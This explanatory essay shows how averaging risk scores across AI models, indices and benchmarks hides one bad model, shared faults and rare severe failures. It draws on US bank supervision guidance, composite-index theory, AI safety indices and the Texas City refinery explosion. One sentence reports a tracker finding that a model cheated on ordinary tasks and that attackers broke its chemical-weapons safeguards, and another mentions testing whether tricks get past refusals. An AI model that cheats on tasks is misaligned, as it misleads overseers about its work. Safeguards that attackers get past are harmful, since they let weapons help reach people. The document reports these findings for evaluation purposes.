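# How one summary risk score for many AI models hides rare and correlated failures

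## What a summary risk score is and what it leaves out

A summary risk score is a single number, grade or colour that stands for the risk of many AI models. Organisations produce one because their directors cannot read every test result. A large bank may run one model to detect card fraud, another to answer customers, and dozens more to price loans or screen payments. Its staff give each model a risk score, which is a number or grade for how likely the model is to fail or how bad a failure could be. They then combine the scores using an aggregation rule, which may be a formula or an agreed procedure. Executives receive the result as a summary score for the bank's whole portfolio of models. Some outside organisations similarly publish one safety grade for an AI company.

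Any summary discards detail, which becomes a problem when that detail would have changed a decision. A summary risk score can hide one bad model among many good ones, rare but severe failures, and failures that affect many models at once. Banks and their supervisors dealt with versions of all three before language models existed, so much of the relevant evidence comes from finance.

### From a test to the boardroom

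Suppose a bank uses a model to flag suspicious card payments. Testers run the model on 100,000 past payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and it misses 40 of the frauds. Most of the 40 are small and scattered, but eleven are large payments from a single evening when the bank's customer data arrived late. At this stage the testers know how often the model misses fraud, what each miss cost, and what set off the worst ones.

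Next, the bank turns the test record into a risk score. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal regulators, lists the typical factors. Inherent risk covers a model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank can measure by, say, the size of the loan book the model affects. Purpose is more a matter of judgement. For example, a model that helps a bank meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than one that does not. Exposure and purpose together determine the model's "materiality", and the bank assesses the overall risk by considering inherent risk in light of materiality.

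The fraud model's "medium" grade already combines how severe a failure is with how often it happens, so a reader who sees only the grade cannot tell a frequent, mild failure from a grave one that almost never happens. The grade also leaves out the late data feed entirely.

Scores often become tiers, with heavier controls for the higher ones, and supervisors use tiers too. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that the umbrella group for US state regulators, which supervise about 79% of the country's banks, had published risk tiers that examiners may use. In an illustrative method, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), the federal supervisor of national banks, suggests classifying AI systems by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives them, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication.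 Its example is a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This seems a sensible way to grade one system, but two models at opposite ends of the same tier get the same grade.

The tiers then go into a portfolio table with one row per model. Banks call this a model inventory. The federal agencies want it to hold enough information for managing risk "at the individual and aggregate levels", but they let the bank choose the columns. The invented bank's columns are the model's name, owner, tier and last review date. The fraud model in row 7 and a model that sets credit limits in row 12 are both "medium", and no column records that they depend on the same customer data feed.

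Finally, the risk team summarises the scores. It may take a simple average, weight the average by importance, count the models in each tier, or report the colour of the worst one. Suppose it takes a simple average and gets 1.4 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5, which appears on the board's slide as a green circle. Someone on the testing team still remembers the evening when the feed was late, but a director can't learn about it from the green circle.

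### Loss, average and tail

In risk measurement, a loss is the harm from failures over a fixed period, measured in a unit such as pounds, hours of lost service, or people wrongly refused a loan. A probability is a number from 0% to 100% for how likely an event is. A bank can estimate the probability of card fraud by counting past cases. A new AI model often has no past severe failures to count, in which case the "1%" in a risk table is somebody's judgement.

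To see how the other terms work, imagine 100 equally likely versions of next year, lined up from the smallest loss to the largest. In 90 of them the bank loses nothing, in nine it loses £1 million, and in one it loses £41 million. The whole line-up is the distribution of losses. The average, which statisticians also call the expected loss, is the total divided by 100:

(90 × £0 + 9 × £1 million + 1 × £41 million) / 100 = £0.5 million

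In no version of the year does the bank actually lose £0.5 million. "Expected" is a technical word here and does not mean "likely".

A quantile marks a position in the line. The 95% quantile is the smallest loss that at least 95 of the 100 years do not exceed, here £1 million. The tail is the far end of the line, which holds the rare, worst outcomes. Here it is the single year with the £41 million loss, which accounts for 82% of the average.

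All of these terms apply to one model or to a whole portfolio, but only the average is easy to work out for a portfolio from the figures for its models. As long as the portfolio's loss is the sum of its models' losses, its expected loss is the sum of their expected losses, however the models are linked. A large part of the appeal of averages is that nobody has to find out how the models are connected. Quantiles and tails are harder to work out because they depend on whether the models' bad years coincide.

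### What US bank supervisors ask for

American regulators have told banks since 2011 to look at their models together as well as one by one. That year, the Federal Reserve asked banks in supervisory letter SR 11-7 to manage model risk "both from individual models and in the aggregate". On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 and kept the idea almost unchanged. They define aggregate risk as risk from interactions and dependencies among models, from shared assumptions, data and methods, and from anything else that could harm several models at once.

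Every item in that definition involves a relationship between models. A tester who examines one model alone will not find these relationships, and a table with one row per model will not show them unless someone adds a column for them. So even if a bank rates each model carefully, averaging the ratings does not measure aggregate model risk as the regulators define it.

SR 26-2 contains no formula for turning the definition into a number. It is also not binding. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets.

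SR 26-2 omits some older advice that bears directly on summary scores. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third agency, adopted the 2011 text in 2017. Its version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), advised banks that a range of outputs is often a better signal of uncertainty than a point estimate, because it avoids "spurious precision". It also called for reports that suit decision makers whose background differs from the modellers', and it counted oversight by the board and senior management as part of managing model risk. SR 26-2 has no advice on ranges and does not mention a bank's own board of directors.

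The definition of a model also changed. The older definition, which the FDIC text repeats, covered methods that started from expert judgement, as long as they produced a number. A formula that combines risk grades into a summary score could arguably have counted as a model, which would have given a bank reason to validate it. The 2026 definition excludes simple arithmetic of the kind people do in spreadsheets. Averaging 20 risk scores is simple arithmetic, so the calculation that summarizes the risk of all a bank's models for its board probably falls outside the guidance on checking models.

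SR 26-2 also leaves out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. According to a footnote, this is because both are novel and changing quickly. Other kinds of AI model stay within scope. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026), a list that runs to 11 September, nearly five months after the notice, includes no such request. The closest item is a call for comments on proposed guidance about third-party risk.

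The OCC has meanwhile acted alone. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, announced the examiner framework that contains the tiering method. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what US law calls artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC tells examiners that the framework implies no "requirement to aggregate SI risk" across systems.

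Other parts of the framework come closer to the older concern with aggregate risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, a bank's monitoring may cover both average performance and infrequent events that could do serious harm. Its internal reports may also include concentrations, where it would be natural to record that twelve systems depend on one supplier. The framework requires neither, since it creates no new expectations for banks.

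*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI models. The article's sources also expected banks to have to pay more attention to their dependence on outside technology providers. Supervisors evidently know that models can fail together, but neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework gives a method for including that risk in the summary score a bank shows its board.

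### Three portfolios with the same average

Three invented portfolios make the difficulty precise. Each holds 20 models, and "failure" means a severe failure at some point in a given year.

| Portfolio | How the models fail | Average yearly chance of failure per model | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each model fails independently with probability 1% | 1% | 0.2 |
| B | One shared fault, with probability 1%, makes all 20 fail together | 1% | 0.2 |
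| C | One model fails with probability 20%, and the other 19 never fail | 1% | 0.2 |

Models fail "independently" when the failure of one doesn't change the probability that another fails. The expected number of failures is the sum of the 20 separate probabilities, which is 20 × 0.01 = 0.20 in A and B, and 0.20 + 19 × 0 = 0.20 in C. As with expected losses, links between the models don't change the sum.

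A board that receives the average sees 1% in all three cases. In portfolio C, averaging hides the bad model, but anyone who reads the table will find it. The tables for A and B are identical, with 1% in all twenty rows, so no aggregation rule that uses only the rows can distinguish them. Yet the chance that all 20 models fail in the same year is 1% in B and 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, in A.

The three cases are deliberately extreme so that each isolates a single pattern of failure. In real portfolios, models are rarely wholly independent, and a single fault rarely makes them all fail at once.

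### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on a summary score alone runs as follows.

1. The summary score depends only on the separate risk scores.
2. Separate scores carry no information about joint failure.
3. Averaging lets good scores offset bad ones.
4. Scores that rest on tests rarely contain the worst events.

Conclusion: portfolios with equal summary scores can need different decisions.

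The three portfolios call for different decisions. The owner of portfolio C should repair or withdraw one model. The risk in B doesn't come from a single model, so its owner would do better to remove the fault the models share, or to pay for a fallback that doesn't have it. Neither measure would help much in A.

The argument does not need all four premises. If a summary depends only on separate scores (A), and separate scores contain no information about joint failure (B), then the conclusion already follows for anyone who cares about losing all 20 models together. Premise C, about offsetting, supports the same conclusion in another way. The point about tests would matter even to an organisation with one model, because it concerns whether the scores are right.

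Each premise has a weakness. An organisation can make the first one false by giving its aggregation rule more information, such as a map of which models share a supplier. The claim about joint failure is a little too strong, because separate scores do set an upper limit. All 20 models cannot fail together more often than any one of them fails, so if each has a 1% yearly chance of failure, the chance that all of them fail together is between zero and 1%. Portfolio B is at the top of that range. A board that could accept a 1% yearly chance of total failure would not need to know whether it had A or B. Most boards would presumably want to know where in the range their portfolio falls.

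Averages and similar rules let good scores offset bad ones, but an organisation can choose a different rule. Reporting the worst score would expose the bad model in C, though it would still give A and B the same result. To find out whether the tests miss the worst events, the organisation would have to check how often severe failures in real use had no counterpart in testing.

Equal scores can hide different needs, but how often they do in practice depends on how AI models fail. An organisation loses little by averaging if its models fail independently, at similar rates and with similar consequences.

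## How averages let good scores offset bad ones

In portfolio C, averaging hid one bad model among 19 good ones. People who build composite indices, which combine many measurements into one number, call this effect compensation. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, define it as the possibility of offsetting a disadvantage on some variables with a large enough advantage on another. The formula used to combine the scores determines how much compensation is possible, so the same scores can allow a lot of it or none.

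### One set of scores under three rules

Suppose a hospital is choosing between three chatbots for its patients. Testers score each from 0 to 100 on three hazards. A higher score means a safer chatbot, unlike on the bank's scale, where 1 was the safest.

| Chatbot | Privacy | Fraud | Self-harm | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 30 |
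| Birch | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65 |
| Cedar | 80 | 75 | 48 | 67.7 | 66.0 | 48 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product, so Ash gets (90 × 90 × 30)^(1/3) = 62.4. The minimum is the lowest score. Ash ranks first by arithmetic mean, Cedar by geometric mean and Birch by minimum.

The rules differ in what it takes to make up for a loss. Under the arithmetic mean, one extra point on privacy always makes up for one point lost on self-harm. Under the geometric mean, the gain must match the loss in proportion. One point is a thirtieth of Ash's self-harm score but a ninetieth of its privacy score, so Ash would need about three more points on privacy to make up for one lost on self-harm. Under the minimum, no improvement in privacy would help Ash.

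All three belong to one family, the power mean of order r:

M = ((x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ) / n)^(1/r)

Setting r to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As r approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as r falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. Mazziota and Pareto (2022) use this family to relate r to how much compensation an index allows. They give each region of Italy a well-being interval instead of a single score, and the interval's width depends on the level of compensation. If the hospital used the minimum and the arithmetic mean as the ends, Ash's interval would run from 30 to 70, and Birch would stay at 65. Ash's interval seems more useful to a buyer than either 30 or 70 alone.

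### A weight is a price

Suppose the hospital decides that self-harm matters most and gives it half the weight, with a quarter each for privacy and fraud. Birch then scores 65, Cedar 62.75 and Ash 60, which reverses the order under equal weights.

The hospital's weights determine how many points gained on one hazard offset a point lost on another, though the hospital may think of them as recording how important self-harm is. In a weighted average, the summary score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each w is a weight. Losing one point on variable j lowers the total by wⱼ, and gaining one on variable r raises it by wᵣ, so it takes wⱼ/wᵣ points on r to restore the total. For the hospital, that is 0.5/0.25, so two points gained on privacy offset one point lost on self-harm. This rate is the same whether the self-harm score drops from 95 to 94 or from 5 to 4. A chatbot with 0 on self-harm and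 100 on the other two hazards would score 50, the same as one with 50 on all three.

Munda and Nardo prove that this ratio is the only meaning a weight can have in a weighted average. They quote advice to give more significant components greater weight from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes many such indices, and they call the usual practice theoretically inconsistent. They point out that in a sustainability index built this way, enough economic growth can offset any amount of environmental destruction. Yet weighted averages are still the most widely used rule, according to the literature review in *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021).

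An index builder who wants to keep the weighted average can ask people directly about trade-offs, such as how many points gained on privacy would make up for losing one point on self-harm. With n variables, this method requires n − 1 such answers, and the scores must be known without uncertainty. Munda and Nardo concede that this is much harder than asking people what matters.

For weights meant to express importance, Munda and Nardo recommend rules in the tradition of Condorcet, the eighteenth-century voting theorist. These rules compare options in pairs, and each variable adds its weight to the option that scores better on it. Only the order of the scores matters. In the hospital's case, with equal weights, Ash wins because it beats both Birch and Cedar on two of the three hazards. Specialists call such rules non-compensatory because a large margin on one hazard doesn't offset a loss on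 another. But the size of Ash's loss on self-harm doesn't count either, so a rule can be non-compensatory in this technical sense and still not protect anyone from a very bad score.

### The choice of scale

Exchange rates also depend on units. Munda and Nardo imagine three countries. Country A has a GDP of €32 billion and one million people, B has €80 billion and three million, and C has €100 billion and five million. They protect 60%, 70% and 40% of their species. An index builder might express each figure as a percentage of the best country's, then average GDP and species protection equally. With total GDP, B comes first with 90 and A last with 59. With GDP per person and the same weights, A comes first with 93 and B second with 92.

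Total GDP and GDP per person measure different things, so the choice between them is arguably substantive. The chatbot example avoids this objection. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes min-max scaling, a common way to put variables on the same scale. It subtracts the lowest observed value from each value and divides the result by the range, so that on a 100-point scale the worst performer gets 0 and the best gets 100. Averaging the three chatbots' rescaled scores with equal weights gives Ash 66.7, Cedar 50.5 and Birch 33.3.

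Suppose we add a fourth chatbot, Dogwood, which scores 0 on privacy, 0 on fraud and 50 on self-harm. No buyer would choose it, but its two zeros stretch the privacy and fraud scales, which shrinks the gaps between the other three chatbots on those hazards. Although the test results for Ash, Birch and Cedar haven't changed, Birch moves from last to first with 81.5, Cedar is second with 74.5, and Ash drops to third, still with 66.7.

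Even on a settled scale, a variable's weight can differ from its influence. If all the chatbots scored 40 on self-harm, that hazard would have no effect on their ranking, whatever its weight. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) compared the stated importance of variables in existing indices with a measure of their influence, and found that in most instances correlations between variables prevent developers from reaching the stated importance with any set of non-negative weights. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) offers an algebraic method that makes each variable's share of the variation in the index match its intended weight, but the method still allows good scores to offset bad ones.

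### What happened when the Human Development Index changed its mean

The best-known attempt to limit this offsetting is the United Nations Development Programme's 2010 revision of its Human Development Index (HDI), which combines a country's life expectancy, education and income. The HDI had been the arithmetic mean of three sub-indices, and critics had objected that a country could make up for short lives with high income at a fixed rate. The agency switched to the geometric mean. A 1% fall in one sub-index now lowers the HDI by the same percentage whichever sub-index falls, and a country with uneven results scores below a country with even results and the same arithmetic mean.

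Martin Ravallion, an economist then at the World Bank, objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the new formula had greatly reduced the value the HDI implicitly puts on longer life in poor countries. He warned that a poor country's HDI could rise with a little economic growth even if its life expectancy fell.

A hypothetical country has sub-indices of 0.5 for health, 0.4 for education and 0.1 for income. Health then falls 10%, to 0.45, and income rises 12%, to 0.112. The old formula, an arithmetic mean, would lower the index from 0.333 to 0.321. The new formula, a geometric mean, would raise it slightly, from 0.271 to 0.272, because it depends on proportional changes, and income's small gain is proportionally larger than health's loss.

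A single zero also makes the whole geometric mean zero, so the agency has to set the bottom of each scale below any real country's value, and the exact choice affects the ranking. With the arithmetic mean, moving a scale's zero point shifts every country's result by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

Ravallion's objection matters for anyone who uses a geometric mean as a safer way to combine risk scores. Raising the lowest score by a given amount increases the geometric mean more than raising any other score by the same amount, whatever the lowest score measures. If a bank's lowest score is for documentation and its second lowest is for fraud losses, better documentation could hide higher fraud losses. The objection doesn't justify using the arithmetic mean instead, because its fixed rate of exchange between scores may be just as hard to defend.

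### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts assess nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The reviewers read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise, weighing the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. It then averaged the reviewers' numbers within each domain and averaged the six domain scores.

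| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |

Existential safety covers how well a company is prepared for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic got a D+ there, worth 1.3 points. An F would have lowered its score in that domain, one of six, to zero and its overall score by about 0.22 to 2.44, which is still above OpenAI's 2.28.

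The published letters seem to be rounded down, since those in Anthropic's row average only 2.55, less than its overall score. Its real score in existential safety could therefore be anything up to just under 1.7, the threshold for a C-. If it was that high, an F would have left Anthropic with about 2.38 overall, still enough for first place. Its overall lead of 0.38 equals about 2.3 points in a single domain, which is more than its entire score in existential safety, so it would have stayed first with any grade in that domain.

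This doesn't make the ranking wrong, because no other company did better in existential safety. OpenAI also got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the remaining six companies all got an F. The score of 2.66 is a reasonable guide to which company did best overall, but it doesn't show whether that company is ready for the most extreme risks. Reviewers judged the industry's constructive attempts in that domain "entirely inadequate".

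Scoring each company by its lowest grade would make that weakness clear, but it would also hide differences between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would all get an F. Meta, which scored 1.32 overall, would look no better than Mistral, which scored 0.33, even though Meta has published a safety framework and the reviewers urged Mistral to publish one.

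With equal weights, existential safety also affects the ranking less than you would expect from its one-sixth share, because nearly all the companies do badly in it. Their grades there range from D+ to F, a spread of about 1.3 points, compared with about 2.6 points in information sharing, where they range from B+ to D-. Existential safety therefore can't do much to separate the companies, even if it is the domain that worries the reviewers most.

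Good scores also offset bad ones within domains. Military use of AI is one of nine indicators in the current harms domain. The panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", yet gave it a B- in that domain, the highest grade of the nine companies. The reviewers may have had good reasons, but the letter grade shows neither the criticism nor what outweighed it. It also hides disagreement between reviewers, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Outside the report, people tend to simplify what the top position means. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) began by describing Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, although the experts had only graded it above eight others.

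### Narrower indices and pooled tests

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index is much narrower, so it partly avoids the problem. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, launched it on 1 December 2026 and explained the method in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index scores models rather than companies, using four public evaluations and one of the firm's own, which checks whether common tricks can get past a model's refusals. It includes only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context.

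A narrow index limits which results can offset each other. This index leaves out fairness, so a model's fairness can't offset a bad score for helping with a weapon. But anything left out has a weight of zero, so mishandling private data doesn't lower a model's score.

Artificial Analysis deliberately trades off two scores, the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on the first. It combines them in a mean that weights refusals more heavily. Suppose refusals counted double in an ordinary weighted average. A model that refused all harmful requests but answered only 40% of harmless ones would score 80, and so would a model that refused 80% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones. The first would annoy users by failing to answer most harmless requests, while the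 second would comply with one harmful request in five. A hospital choosing a model would want to know about this difference, which the combined score hides.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has tried two quite different rules for setting overall grades in its AILuminate safety benchmark. In the trial version, which *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) describes, a chatbot's overall grade was the lowest of its seven hazard grades, to minimise the risk of overstating its safety. Five of the 13 systems tested were high risk overall, but only three of them were high risk on every hazard. The other two were high risk on only some hazards, and a more forgiving rule might have hidden those results.

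Version 1.0 dropped the minimum. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that the overall grade now depends on the percentage of unsafe responses across all 12 hazard categories together. The top grade requires at most 0.1% unsafe responses. The other grades are based on how a system's percentage compares with that of a reference system. A system with at most half the reference's rate is "Very Good", and one with at least three times the reference's rate is "Poor".

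Pooling all the responses weights each hazard by its number of test questions. In the trial version, 27,250 of the 43,090 questions were about hate and only 2,290 were about weapons of mass destruction, so the effect could be large. A chatbot that answered one in ten weapons questions unsafely and was otherwise perfect would give 229 unsafe answers, or 0.53% of the total. The reference system's overall rate in that trial was 1.2%, so the chatbot would be graded "Very Good" under the version 1.0 thresholds. On weapons alone, the reference system failed only 0.3% of the time, so the chatbot would be about 33 times worse, and the old rule would have graded it high risk. Version 1.0 has different question counts, so this example illustrates the rule and is not a finding about any product.

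There is a decent statistical argument for pooling, though. A lowest-grade rule is sensitive to bad luck, especially when there are many categories. If a chatbot deserved the same grade on all 12 hazards, and each grade had an independent 5% chance of coming out too low, its overall grade under this rule would be too low 46% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues report substantial uncertainty, mostly from errors by the automated evaluator that judges responses, and say that a result's margin of error can span several grades. The lowest grade would therefore sometimes be the result of an evaluator's mistake.

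### How index makers reply

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that an index may "disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if its construction isn't transparent. It asks index makers either to correct for compensation, where good scores offset bad ones, or to treat it as a real feature of what they are measuring.

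The usual remedy is to publish the sub-scores. The Future of Life Institute prints all six domain grades, and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains how the overall grade breaks down by hazard. This helps readers who check the breakdown, and a hospital that looked up the hazard grades would quickly find the weapons problem. But Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's overall grade for non-technical users who face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system, and a purchasing rule that accepts anything graded "Good" or better doesn't use the sub-scores. Sub-scores are also often averages themselves, and they omit anything that wasn't tested. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" on AILuminate under standard use, and all the models tested became less safe when attackers used adversarial prompts.

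Publishing the lowest sub-score next to the mean takes almost no extra work. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this in its ratings of how reliably 26 AI benchmarks inform real decisions. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, had the third-highest mean, 51, but a minimum of only 4, because it has little protection against developers training on the test. BigBench, a large collection of tasks, ranked eighteenth by its mean and fifth by its minimum. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* goes further and lists a model's result on each benchmark separately. For instance, it shows that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks and that attackers broke its chemical-weapons safeguards in 5.7% of attempts.

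Summary scores are also commonly defended because they allow comparison over time. The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company from one edition to the next. A stable index can reveal a large shift, such as xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 in seven months, but it is much worse at showing that nothing has changed. Anthropic scored 2.67 in the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and 2.66 in the later one. Between the two, its grades fell in two of the six domains, from B to C+ in risk assessment and from A- to B+ in information sharing, and rose in the other four. Some of that movement may come from the method, since the institute added two indicators to current harms and a new member joined the panel. Either way, a director who followed only the total would have concluded that Anthropic had barely changed.

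Finally, index makers argue that a single score creates public pressure. The OECD handbook quotes the view that a bottom line attracts the media, and through them policy makers. This seems right, since the web edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists coverage of past editions in *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *Nature* and many others, and a table of 37 indicators would be unlikely to get as much. The argument explains why someone would publish one number, but a company under pressure to raise its total can do so without fixing its worst problem. The web edition also lists improvements that companies could make "with relatively modest effort". Some of these are demanding, such as restoring abandoned commitments to pause development, but the formula gives no extra credit for difficulty. A company gains 0.17 overall by going up one full letter in either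 information sharing or existential safety.

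## Why rare, severe failures barely move a score

Some of the worst failures are so rare that testers never see one, so the model gets a good score and the average has no bad score to offset. When a test does catch one, the failure usually counts as just one among many.

### Rate, severity and exposure

The expected harm from a type of failure is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = rate × exposure × severity

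A failure's rate is the share of uses in which it happens, its exposure is the number of uses, and its severity is the harm it does each time. Most safety tests measure only the rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

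Imagine a company whose chatbot answers a billion questions a year. It makes two kinds of mistake.

| Failure | Rate | Failures per year | Harm per failure | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2% | 20 million | £10 | £200 million |
| Severe | One in a million | 1,000 | £1 million | £1 billion |

About one in 20,000 failures is severe, but severe failures cause five-sixths of the harm. Eliminating them would raise the chatbot's pass rate only from 97.9999% to 98%.

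Averaging the harm instead of the pass rate does not solve the problem when testers check only 10,000 answers. The true average is £1.20 per answer, but the chance that they see no severe failure is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or 99%. They would then estimate about £0.20 per answer, a sixth of the true figure. In the other 1% of cases, they would almost always see exactly one severe failure and estimate about £100, more than 80 times too high. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but no single test of this size would come close to £1.20.

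Exposure can change without any change to the model. If the company first tries the chatbot on 100,000 questions from its own staff, it should expect 0.1 severe failures. A risk score from that trial would be badly out of date after the public launch, even though the rate of severe failures per question is the same.

Exposure also depends on what people ask. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate on a benchmark by how common that type of request is in a collection of real chats. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of requests involving hate or toxicity. Hate or toxicity requests are also nearly three times as common, so the estimated number of failures per 100,000 queries is about seven for hate and one for self-harm. This estimate assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as the benchmark's. It also leaves out severity, and seven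 hateful replies may well do less harm than one that encourages self-harm.

### What a clean test record can rule out

Suppose a model passes all n of its tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

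p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5%.

After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is three in 10,000, which would allow 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million clean tests, and even then the company in the example could have 1,000 severe failures a year. A report that shows only "0% failures" looks the same after 100 tests as after three million.

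Combining test results from several models makes the record look better than it is for any one of them. If 20 models each pass 10,000 tests, the 200,000 clean tests put an upper bound of 0.0015% on their average failure rate. But the bound for each model is still 0.03%, because all the remaining risk could come from one model, as in portfolio C.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Testers often choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, which can reveal a failure that millions of ordinary prompts would miss, but the resulting failure rate no longer estimates how often the model fails in practice. Test sets also commonly contain many variations on a few themes, in which case 10,000 tests may provide only as much information as a few hundred independent ones.

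### Heavy tails

The examples so far have assumed that every severe failure costs £1 million. Real costs vary, and how much they vary affects how reliable an average is. A cost distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a cost above x falls more slowly than exponentially as x grows. In the table below, the average cost of a failure is £1,000 in both columns. The light-tailed costs follow an exponential distribution, where the chance of a cost above x is e^(−x/1,000). The heavy-tailed costs follow a power law, where that chance is (333/x)^1.5 for costs above £333.

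| | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Failures costing over £10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 160 |
| Failures costing over £100,000 | Fewer than 1 in 10⁴³ | 1 in 5,200 |
| Share of total cost from failures over £10,000 | 0.05% | 18% |

With the exponential distribution, a risk manager can more or less ignore failures above £10,000. With the power law, a few such failures account for much of the total cost, and a sample that misses them gives too low an average. About two in three large samples would give an average that is too low. Halving the typical error takes about eight times as much data with the power law, compared with four times for the exponential distribution. An organisation can learn how heavy its tail is only from its largest losses, which are also its rarest.

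### Texas City

An organisation can also measure accurately how often one kind of failure happens and still learn little about its worst failure, if the two have different causes. This happened at BP's Texas City oil refinery. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a distillation tower pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without draining any. The tower overfilled, and liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring another 180.

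The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found in its 2007 final report that a very low personal injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of safety at the refinery. Personal injuries come mostly from accidents such as falls. Preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases is a separate discipline called process safety, and the refinery was getting worse at it. The number of incidents in which a substance escaped containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

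In July 2004, the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". The next month, the refinery's process safety manager warned colleagues that process accidents were easy to ignore because they were rare, even though their consequences were severe. A business plan dated 15 March 2005 included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance that year "may be the best ever".

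According to a BP vice president cited by the CSB, senior executives considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. The CSB also found that the national workplace safety agency had given less attention to rare catastrophes because it focused on sites with high injury rates.

A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, came to the same view of BP's five US refineries. As Izundu reported for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, it concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel's own report, from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), also warned that time without a process accident is "not necessarily an indication that all is well". The mathematics of clean records supports this. Ten years without an explosion can rule out, with 95% confidence, only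 a yearly chance above about 26%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30%, as it is less accurate for small n.)

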